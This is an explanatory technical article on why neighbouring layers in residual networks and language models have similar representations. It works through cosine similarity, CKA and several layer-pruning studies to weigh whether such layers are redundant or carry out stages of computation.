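# Similar Layers in Neural Networks: Redundancy or Stages of Processing?

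## Layers, their representations and how similarity between them is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by sending it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on another list, its representation of the input. In trained networks, researchers often find long runs of neighbouring layers whose representations are almost identical. They have found this pattern in image classifiers and in transformers, the type of network that most current language models use.

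Two layers may hold nearly the same representation because the computation between them is redundant, in which case deleting layers would reduce the compute needed to run the model. But the similarity could also arise because these networks add each layer's output to its input, even if the computation between the layers does a lot. Distinguishing between these explanations requires care about what a similarity score measures.

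### Layers, residual connections and updates

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of $L$ layers as a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, one for each layer. The representation at layer $l$ is the output of the first $l$ functions, a vector with one number (an activation) for each neuron. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector at every layer.

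Nothing in this chain makes a layer's output look like its input. The resemblance comes in with the residual connection, which He, Zhang, Ren and Sun introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) because very deep image networks trained badly without it. Their formula is $y = F(x) + x$. A shortcut carries the input $x$ around the layer and adds it to whatever the layer computes; in its basic form the shortcut has no parameters of its own. Write $h_l$ for the representation that enters layer $l$ and $u_l$ for what the layer computes, its update, and the rule becomes

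$$h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$$

so that the layer contributes only a change.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the two parts of a transformer layer's update. Attention, which moves information between tokens, computes $a_l$ from a normalised copy of $h_l$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, then computes $m_l$ from a normalised copy of $h_l + a_l$. The update is the sum of the two, $u_l = a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. The first vector in the series is the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token before any processing. The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and the updates.

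### Cosine similarity

The simplest way to compare a token's vectors at two layers is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers compute it token by token and take the average. The lengths of the vectors drop out, which suits transformers well enough, since each layer normalises its input anyway. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, describe how pruning researchers turn the cosine into a relevance score for a layer: one minus the cosine between the layer's input and its output, averaged over all tokens in a sample of texts. A layer whose output equals its input scores zero. (Hinostroza and colleagues themselves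 argue against treating a low score as proof that a layer is unimportant.)

In a residual network, high cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is almost inevitable. Let $r$ be the length of a layer's update divided by the length of $h_l$, the vector it is added to. If $r$ is below 1, the cosine between $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$ is at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, whatever the update's direction. An update a tenth as long as $h_l$ leaves the cosine at about 0.995 or above, however important that update is to the network's output.

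In trained models, the update a layer adds is short relative to the vector it receives. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran seven sizes of the OPT language model on ordinary web text and compared each layer with the next. In the largest, OPT-175B, the cosine was about 0.99 for every consecutive pair from the second layer on, and the largest change came in the first layer. The paper also measured the lengths separately and found the incoming vector far longer than what attention or the MLP added to it. If the update were at right angles to the incoming vector, a cosine of 0.99 would correspond to an update about 14% as long. *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026) reports the same effect inside a single layer, in small transformers that process tables of data. Similarity to the layer's input dropped after normalisation and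 attention, then rose sharply once the residual connection had added the input back.

So a score of 0.99 between neighbours is mostly a statement about relative lengths. What the short vector contains is a separate matter.

### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity needs both layers to have the same number of neurons, and it treats neuron 5 in one layer as the counterpart of neuron 5 in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided both requirements by comparing relations between inputs. Take $n$ inputs at one layer and compute the dot product of every pair. This gives an $n$-by-$n$ table of which inputs lie close together at that layer and which lie far apart. Do the same at the other layer. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two tables, with each table laid out as one long vector.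 The usual formula reaches the same number directly from the representations:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the two layers' representations of the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

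The two measures ignore different things. Suppose one of the two layers undergoes a change and the other stays as it is:

| Change to one layer's representations | Average cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by the same positive number | same | same |
| Multiply each input's vector by its own positive number | same | changes |
| Rotate all of them together, or reorder the neurons | changes | same |
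| Add the same vector to all of them | changes | same |
| Stretch some directions more than others | changes | changes |

Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so a score should not depend on it. Some earlier measures were also unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights and used each measure to match a given layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best of the older canonical-correlation measures 15.1%. This shows that CKA can match layers across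 networks, but it doesn't show whether a layer does anything useful.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most, which makes it sensitive to a few outlying inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that the plain formula also needs a correction for bias when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

A small example shows how the two measures can differ. Four inputs have two-dimensional representations at layers A and B. The first coordinate is 10 for every input at both layers. The second is +1, +1, −1, −1 at layer A and +1, −1, +1, −1 at layer B. The average cosine between the layers is 0.99, because the large first coordinate outweighs the second, which is the only one that varies between inputs. CKA is exactly 0, because layer A separates the first two inputs from the last two, while layer B separates the odd-numbered inputs from the even-numbered ones, and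 these groupings are unrelated. Subtracting each layer's mean before taking the cosine lowers the average cosine to 0 as well, but only some researchers do this.

In trained transformers, cosine similarity and CKA usually agree. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared every layer of a small vision transformer with its last layer and found that both measures followed the same trend. Since CKA ignores rotation but cosine similarity doesn't, they concluded that the layers rotate the representation little or not at all, which they attributed to the residual connections. To test this explanation, they trained two nine-layer perceptrons on handwritten digits, one with residual connections and one without. In the network without them, a layer could have high CKA with the last layer without having high cosine similarity to it or high accuracy when the final classifier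 was applied to it. In the network with residual connections, CKA tracked accuracy.

More recent work tends to report both scores. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) uses CKA to compare the overall arrangement of the inputs and cosine to compare the direction of each one. The choice of score still matters sometimes. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) groups the layers of language models by similarity to merge them. On four of its thirteen models, the grouping by cosine was degenerate by the paper's own criterion, so the method used CKA instead.

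### Reading a heat map

Researchers usually show the similarity between every pair of layers in a network as a single heatmap. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and the colour of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the similarity between layers $i$ and $j$. The diagonal is always 1 because each layer is compared with itself there. In the Google Research post *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen (2021) describes a CKA score of 1 as meaning identical representations. This is a fair shorthand, but strictly the score means that the representations are identical up to rotation, shift and overall scale.

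Similarity maps of image networks often show a checkerboard pattern, which Kornblith and colleagues traced to the architecture. Their map of a 62-layer residual network included activations from both inside the residual units and after the addition. The activations after the addition resembled one another, but those inside the units did not. The pattern disappears when the two kinds are plotted separately, and it has no bearing on whether any layers' work is wasted.

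A bright band along the diagonal means that each layer resembles its neighbours and that the resemblance fades with distance. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows this pattern in LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes, with both cosine similarity and CKA. A bright square is a stronger pattern because even the first and last layers of a long run are alike. Such a run is an aligned group, known in the literature as "block structure". Jiang and colleagues found both patterns in one architecture. When they trained their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, the band widened into a bright square over the later layers. When they trained it on the much larger ImageNet, the band was narrow throughout, and layers far apart were almost orthogonal.

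Residual connections cannot fully explain the squares. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) described aligned groups of layers in image networks and still saw them after removing the residual connections.

### Twenty updates

How much can happen inside a bright square? Take a starting vector of length 1 and add an update of length 0.1 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras the result has length $\sqrt{1.01}$, and its cosine with the start is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995. Now add nineteen more updates of the same length, each at right angles to the start and to all the updates before it. After $k$ updates

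$$\cos(h_0, h_k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.01k}}$$

which for $k = 20$ is 0.91. On a heat map with a scale from 0 to 1 the entire run would be one bright square, with no cell below 0.91. Yet the vector now contains twenty directions that were absent at the start. A later layer can recover any one of them exactly, by taking the dot product with that direction, because the other nineteen contribute nothing to it.

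Similar representations therefore do not imply that the updates are similar or that they do little. If anything, similar updates move the vector further from its start than varied ones do. If all twenty updates had pointed the same way, the cosine with the starting vector would have dropped to 0.45, although the later vectors would still closely resemble each other because they all lean towards the repeated direction. Updates along the vector itself leave the cosine at exactly 1 while the vector's length grows from 1 to 3.

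Researchers still often infer that a layer is redundant from its high similarity to the previous one, although this example shows that the inference can fail. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) argues that, because of the residual architecture, very high similarity between adjacent layers means the later one "contributes little new information and is therefore highly redundant". It labels a run of layers as idle when their adjacent similarity is above 95%, a threshold that all twenty layers of the example would meet. But the residual architecture makes high similarity likely whether or not a layer contributes anything, which weakens the inference. The example proves only that layers can do substantial work and still have similar representations. The updates in a real aligned group might be noise, or might go in directions that no later layer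 uses, and the cosine similarity would be the same.

Gahtan and Galil (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same geometry to set a benchmark for real models. Their "effective depth" summarises in one number how quickly similarity falls with the distance between layers. For orthogonal updates, the most varied kind possible, the reference value is $2L/(L+1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. One can derive the same expression by hand. In a running sum of equally long orthogonal updates, the squared cosine between layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is $i/j$. The average over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself, is $(L+1)/(2L)$, and its reciprocal is the reference value. This value stays below 2 at any depth and is about 1.98 for 100 layers.

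Gahtan and Galil measured sixteen language models, and fifteen came out below the reference, so the layers of those fifteen are more alike than accumulation alone would make them. Gahtan and Galil attribute the gap largely to correlated updates and do not take it as evidence that the depth goes unused. This does not explain why the updates correlate.

### Representational and functional similarity

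All the scores so far measure representational similarity by comparing activations. Functional similarity is about what a network or a part of it does. For whole models, Klabunde and colleagues define it through the models' outputs. If two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. However, two models that behave alike may have quite different representations, and a high representational score does not guarantee similar behaviour, because the score may be insensitive to the differences that affect behaviour.

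Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that function and hidden representation can vary independently in a two-layer linear network, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden representation but leaves the product, and so every output, unchanged. This allows so much freedom that Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution to a classification task in which the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant. Conversely, keeping $W_1$ and changing $W_2$ gives the same hidden representations but a different function. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights did tie the representations to the task, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs did not.

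*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict this, but it defines representational similarity by how well one can reconstruct the entire input. Anything that preserves the whole input also preserves what any deterministic task needs from it. A cosine or CKA of 0.95 falls far short of that condition.

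Two layers of the same network have the same function if they would add the same update when given the same input. Similarity between their representations cannot show whether they would, because the layers receive different inputs and most of what they pass on was already in the residual stream. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* nonetheless describes CKA as capturing "functional equivalence", arguing that layers which transform the data in similar ways will score high. Even if they do, a high score does not show that two layers transform the data in similar ways. In the twenty-update example, no two layers make the same change, yet every pair has nearly the same representation.

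### Three senses of "redundant"

Much of the disagreement over aligned groups comes from the word "redundant", which can mean at least three things. A layer is removable if deleting it reduces the network's performance only slightly. It is interchangeable if swapping it with another layer, or replacing it with another, reduces performance only slightly. It is uninformative if it adds nothing that later processing uses.

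A residual network that adds 3 to a number could keep the running total in one coordinate and have three layers that each add 1. Swapping any two of these layers leaves the total unchanged, so they are interchangeable, but deleting one makes the answer wrong, so none of them is removable. A fourth layer could change only a coordinate that no later layer or output depends on, which would make it uninformative and hence removable. It would not be interchangeable with the other three, because replacing one of them with a copy of it would leave the total short by 1.

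Suppose the network has two more layers, each of which increases a flag's value when the number is negative, and a later step that only checks whether the flag is above zero. Deleting either layer has no effect, but deleting both loses the sign. Each is removable on its own even though the later step uses what they add, so an experiment that deletes one layer at a time would make both seem dispensable. Uninformative layers are always removable, but a removable layer may be a backup for another, so evidence that a layer is redundant in one sense does not establish that it is redundant in the others.

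### Three views of aligned groups

Researchers interpret aligned groups as redundancy, as one kind of computation repeated in small steps, or as a stage in which the network gradually builds features. They disagree about whether the similarity comes from a few extreme inputs and whether it predicts what happens when someone removes a layer. They also disagree about whether similar layers compute the same function, and whether later layers in the group build on the results of earlier ones or could each have worked without them.

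## The view that similar layers are redundant

A layer whose output almost equals its input seems to do almost nothing. Spelled out, the argument for treating it as spare has four steps:

1. On real data the layer's output nearly coincides with its input, so the layer is close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged.
2. Deleting the layer therefore gives the next layer nearly the same vector as before.
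3. Later layers turn a small change in what they receive into a small change in the network's output.
4. So the network works about as well without the layer.

A similarity score supports the claim about the layer itself, but the claim about later layers needs separate evidence. Let $G$ stand for everything that comes after layer $l$. The network's output is $G(h_l + u_l)$ with the layer and $G(h_l)$ without it. For a short update,

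$$G(h_l + u_l) - G(h_l) \approx J u_l$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$ at $h_l$. Cosine similarity depends on $h_l$ and $u_l$ but not on $J$, and $J$ may magnify some directions a great deal. In the twenty-update example, deleting one layer wipes out a direction that a later layer may depend on, although the cosines in the run are all high. Small changes may matter downstream, and only experiments can settle how often they do.

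Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, gave a more careful version of the argument. Each layer computes its update from the sum so far in the residual stream, so the updates are not independent. If they were, and there were many of them, losing a few would hardly matter. Instead, deleting a layer gives the next one an input it was not trained on. Gromov and colleagues expected this mismatch to be very damaging in general, but mild where the representation changes slowly from layer to layer. They also predicted that deep layers would be safer to delete than early ones, since deleting an early layer disturbs the input of every layer after it.

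### Image networks

The redundancy reading goes back to the study in which Nguyen and colleagues first described aligned groups. They trained residual networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks were 14 to 164 convolutions deep and up to ten times the standard width, with ten training runs for each size. The small networks had no aligned group, but deeper or wider ones did, mostly in the last two of their three stages (a stage is a series of layers that work at the same image resolution). The group appeared in every run of these larger networks, though its position and size varied.

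Nguyen and colleagues then kept the architecture fixed and cut the training set. Aligned groups now appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none when trained on the full data. Their appearance therefore depends on the network's size relative to its data, as one would expect if the groups consist of capacity that the task doesn't need. The small benefit of extra depth also supports this view, at least on CIFAR-10, where going from 56 to 164 convolutions raised test accuracy only from 94.2% to 94.4%.

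Nguyen and colleagues also trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the image's class. Probe accuracy rose steadily from input to output in networks without an aligned group, but barely improved across the group in networks with one. In another experiment, they deleted residual units one at a time, working backwards from the end of each stage and leaving the residual connections in place. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with an aligned group, but lowered it considerably in networks without one. The size of the loss seemed to depend on how large and clear the group was.

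Together these findings are good evidence that many layers in the groups could be removed. They are weaker evidence that the layers were uninformative, because a linear probe detects only class information that a linear classifier can already use, and a layer might be preparing information that a later layer makes linearly readable. Nguyen and colleagues wrote cautiously that the pattern "could be an indication of redundant modules", and in their 2021 post that the layers may not refine the representation as efficiently as one would expect. They also checked that the layers in a group still compute nonlinear functions of their input, and traced the high CKA to a single dominant direction of variation that the group passes along.

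### Deleting layers from language models

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, applied the same reasoning to language models. They introduced the one-minus-cosine relevance score under the name Block Influence ("block" is a common name for a transformer layer):

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{h_{l,t} \cdot h_{l+1,t}}{\lVert h_{l,t} \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1,t} \rVert}\right]$$

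The average runs over texts $x$ and tokens $t$. Men and colleagues run the model on a sample of books, rank its layers by this score and delete the lowest-scoring ones, without retraining. They removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models and tested the pruned models on thirteen tasks. These include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores 25%, and XSum, in which the model writes summaries.

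| Model | Parameters removed | Average of 13 tasks | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(For Llama-2-13B the paper's introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2 after pruning, instead of the 54.7 in its results.)

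The pruned models kept 85% to 92% of their average score. Two methods that narrow the network instead of shortening it kept only 40% to 73%. Men and colleagues concluded that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width. Mamba-2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer, kept 90% of its average score after a quarter of it was deleted, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

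The pruned models are somewhat worse than these averages suggest. Even before pruning, Llama-2-13B scored no better than guessing on two tasks, with 33% on one with three possible answers and 50% on one with two, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. Pruning also left both 7B models unable to summarise. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer.

Perplexity is more sensitive to layer removal than multiple-choice accuracy. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as uncertain as it is for the model, so lower is better. Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from a copy of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at reduced precision. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 43%, but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. A model can become much worse at predicting text and still rank the correct answer above three wrong ones.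 The experiment shows that these layers could be removed without lowering MMLU accuracy, which is a narrower finding than the paper's subtitle, *Layers in Large Language Models are More Redundant Than You Expect*, suggests.

Gromov and colleagues removed a whole run of consecutive layers at once. They measured how far the representation turns across the run by the angular distance

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+n} \rVert}\right)$$

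at the last token of a text, averaged over many texts. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. For a chosen number of layers $n$, the method finds the starting layer with the smallest distance, deletes the $n$ layers from there on and joins up the ends.

A brief round of retraining, called healing, then repairs the join. It used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Llama-2's original training used about two trillion tokens, so healing used less than 0.02% as much text.

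With healing, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were deleted, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came when 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could therefore lose nearly half of its 80 layers and still answer about as many MMLU questions correctly. Next-token prediction loss after healing instead rose slowly, in proportion to the number of layers removed, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell with any amount of pruning.

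The heat maps also fitted the predictions. In most of the models, the deeper layers were the most similar to each other, except for the last one or few, which changed the representation a lot. This suggested a cruder method that keeps the final layer and deletes the ones just before it, without measuring similarity. It did badly without healing but nearly matched the similarity-based method with it. Gromov and colleagues took this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the join and does not add new knowledge to the model.

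Their inference is plausible given how little text the healing used. But the crude method failed badly until retraining had adapted the remaining layers, so removing layers that barely changed the vector could still change the output a lot. Healing shows that a little retraining can compensate for the missing layers on these tasks. Men and colleagues gained less from retraining. They replaced the deleted layers of Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and trained the result, which raised the average score from 41.2 to 43.2, still short of the original 47.8.

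### A proposed cause: the curse of depth

If deep layers do little, something in the design or training of language models should explain why. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the position of the normalisation. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer (Pre-LN). The original transformer normalised after adding the update (Post-LN), which makes deep models hard to train. Pre-LN solved that problem, but *DepthBench* (2026) points out that a deep model that can be trained will not necessarily use its later layers.

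Under Pre-LN, a layer works from a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the length of its update doesn't depend on the stream's length. The stream is a running sum and keeps growing. If the updates are equally long and uncorrelated, its length grows with the square root of the number of layers. An update is then about 32% as long as the stream after ten layers and 11% after eighty. Men and colleagues gave much the same derivation for a network with random weights. Some of the high similarity between deep layers is therefore present before training starts.

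Sun and colleagues went further and considered derivatives. For an attention or MLP part $f$ that receives $x$ and outputs $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f(\mathrm{LN}(x))}{\partial \mathrm{LN}(x)} \, \frac{\partial \mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

Normalisation divides by the size of $x$, so the last factor shrinks as the stream grows, and the derivative approaches the identity matrix $I$. Assuming that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, Sun and colleagues proved that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the derivative of the whole network stays below a fixed bound however many layers it has. They interpret this as the deep layers becoming identity maps.

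The proof is less decisive than the paper's summary suggests. The theorem also allows linear growth, in which case the bound keeps rising with depth and the collapse does not follow. A layer can also have a derivative near $I$ and still change its input. For example, a layer that adds the same long vector to every input has a derivative of exactly $I$.

The experiments are more persuasive. Sun and colleagues deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek models, all Pre-LN, and found that deleting most of the deep layers one at a time caused little or no loss on MMLU. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, deleting deep layers hurt performance a lot and deleting early ones hurt it little. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation was applied, and found the same contrast. Which layers can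 be removed therefore depends on where normalisation is applied, not on depth alone.

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised copy at layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 without it. Perplexity fell from 26.7 to 25.8 at that size and from 17.0 to 15.7 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from about 14.7 to 12.2. Neighbouring layers became less alike, and deleting deep layers reduced accuracy more than it did without the scaling.

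This is the best support for the claim that ordinary deep layers waste capacity, since a model of the same size did better once its deep layers mattered more. Part of the gain might come from more stable training, which Sun and colleagues also expect from the scaling. But later work with other methods found the same association. *SiameseNorm* (2026) periodically normalises the main residual stream, and deleting a layer from its models raised the loss more than deleting one from a Pre-LN model, especially on arithmetic. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) kept the normalisation unchanged and found that sparsity is associated with slower variance growth and better use of layers.

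Researchers still disagree about the remedy. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) traces the problem to the growth of the residual stream, which happens whenever updates are added together. It also explains why redundancy is wasteful. A deep layer takes as much computation and memory as an early one, so a model that hardly uses its deep layers wastes a good deal of both.

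*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several designs at up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling, a fix that worked at ordinary depths, got worse beyond 96 layers. Plain Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the redundancy view, under which extra layers should have stopped helping much earlier.

### Similarity across the whole network

Most pruning methods rely on the assumption that redundant layers are adjacent. Two methods from 2026 instead compare every layer with every other. According to the review of earlier work in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), studies usually find redundancy in the middle-to-late layers of language models, while in vision transformers the pattern varies with architecture, training method and size.

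Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, found that the spread of similarity differs between model families. The average cosine between two layers was about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, where similarity fades quickly with distance, and about 0.64 in Qwen3-14B, where it extends across much of the network. Their method sorts the layers into clusters by cosine similarity, spreads the deletions over the clusters and, within each, deletes the layers most similar to the rest. It uses no retraining, so the results show the raw damage:

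| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity before | ShortGPT | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 8.5 | 67.2 | 42.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 13.7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 12.1 | 276.5 | 37.4 |

The improvement over ShortGPT means that the full pattern of similarity contains useful information about which layers to delete together. Scores for single layers lack this information. Yet removing about a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B still raised its perplexity fivefold.

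*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen language models. Non-adjacent pairs outnumbered adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, 125 non-adjacent pairs and 26 adjacent pairs met the threshold.

The ratio is less surprising than it sounds, because a network has far more non-adjacent pairs than adjacent ones. With $L$ layers there are $L-1$ adjacent pairs and $(L-1)(L-2)/2$ others, so the ratio would be $(L-2)/2$ if every pair passed. Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers, has exactly this ratio, 12.0, and all of its layers resemble one another by this standard. In Qwen2.5-7B, 96% of the adjacent pairs passed but only 36% of the non-adjacent ones, so neighbouring layers are still the most likely to be similar. The count mainly confirms that aligned groups span many layers, though the paper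 also found some similarity that skips the middle of the network, since the first few layers of Qwen2.5-7B fall into the same cluster as the last few.

The method treats the layers as a graph in which similarity sets the strength of each link. It divides the graph into as many clusters as there are layers to keep, then keeps the layer with the highest Block Influence in each cluster. The same short retraining follows every method compared. With half the layers removed, the method gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT on twelve of the thirteen models, and the difference was statistically significant on ten. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 26.7, compared with 44.9 for ShortGPT and 71.0 for deleting one continuous run of layers. The shortened model generated text 84% faster.

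The intact Qwen2.5-7B has a perplexity of 6.7, though, so halving the depth clearly hurt the model. Its average accuracy on five multiple-choice reasoning tasks fell from 72.9% to 55.5%. Guessing would give about 35%, so the model kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing. At milder compression, with about two-thirds of the layers kept, the clusters brought no benefit and ShortGPT did slightly better.

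One comparison in the paper is evidence against the view that layers in a cluster are interchangeable. If they were, it should hardly matter which one remains. For Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layer with the highest Block Influence in each cluster gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its cluster gave 450. The paper concludes that clusters have "leaders and followers", with one layer making most of the change and the others adding little. If so, many layers in a cluster may still be removable, as long as the right one remains.

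## The view that similar layers repeat one kind of computation

The layers in an aligned group may all do the same kind of work, each supplying a small part of the result, so that the quality of the result depends on how many layers contribute. This would explain why deleting one layer usually does little harm, while deleting many does a lot. If the layers contributed nothing, the harm should not build up like this.

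On this view, similar layers are like thermometers whose readings are averaged. If 24 cheap thermometers hang in a room, removing one hardly changes the mean, but removing all but two makes it unreliable, even though every thermometer does the same job. Similarly, each layer is removable and largely interchangeable with its neighbours, but still contributes information.

### Early work on image networks

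The idea came from a deletion experiment by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), reported in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. When they deleted any one layer from a 15-layer image network without residual connections, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance. Deleting one layer from a 54-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few layers where the image resolution changes.

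To explain this, they wrote the residual formula out in full. For two layers it reads

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

so the input can go through each layer or around it, and a network of $n$ layers contains $2^n$ paths. (The paths do not contribute separate terms to a sum unless the layers are linear, because $f_2$ acts on the total.) Deleting a layer closes half of the paths in a residual network. In an ordinary network it breaks the only one.

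Deleting layers mostly destroys the long paths. Of the paths that go through ten of the 54 layers, 81% remain after one layer is deleted, 10% after ten and 0.5% after twenty. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths 5 to 17 layers long. Training only 23 randomly chosen layers at a time worked as well as training the full network, with 5.96% error compared with 6.10%.

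Error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues removed more layers at once, reaching about 20% with ten removed, and performance dropped severely with twenty removed. Shuffling the layers also raised the error gradually. They compared the network to an ensemble, a set of separate models whose predictions are averaged, which also gets worse gradually as it loses models.

The ensemble picture does not explain why a layer still works when a deletion changes its input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, answered that the input changes in quality but not in kind. They proposed that all the layers in a stage estimate the same features, the first one roughly and the later ones with more precision. Let $A_i$ be the value that feature $i$ is converging to and $a_i^k$ its value after layer $k$. Their condition is

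$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

which means that every layer's estimate is right on average over the data, however far off it is for a single image. It follows that the updates must average zero. A layer whose predecessor is missing receives a noisier version of the features it expects, and can do much the same with it.

They tested the condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from layer to layer. In the fourth stage, the layers underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it appears because the true target is unknown. If the stage's last output is used as the target, the spread would shrink as the layers approach that output even if the updates were random.

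Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training should produce updates that refine the result. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the final classifier reads the representation $h$. For short updates, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} u_j \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

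Training lowers the left side, which it can do by making the dot products on the right negative. Each update then points partly down the slope of the loss, like a step of gradient descent on the representation instead of the weights. In the trained networks, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at every layer and most negative in the later ones, though it was only about −0.1 at the end of a 110-layer network.

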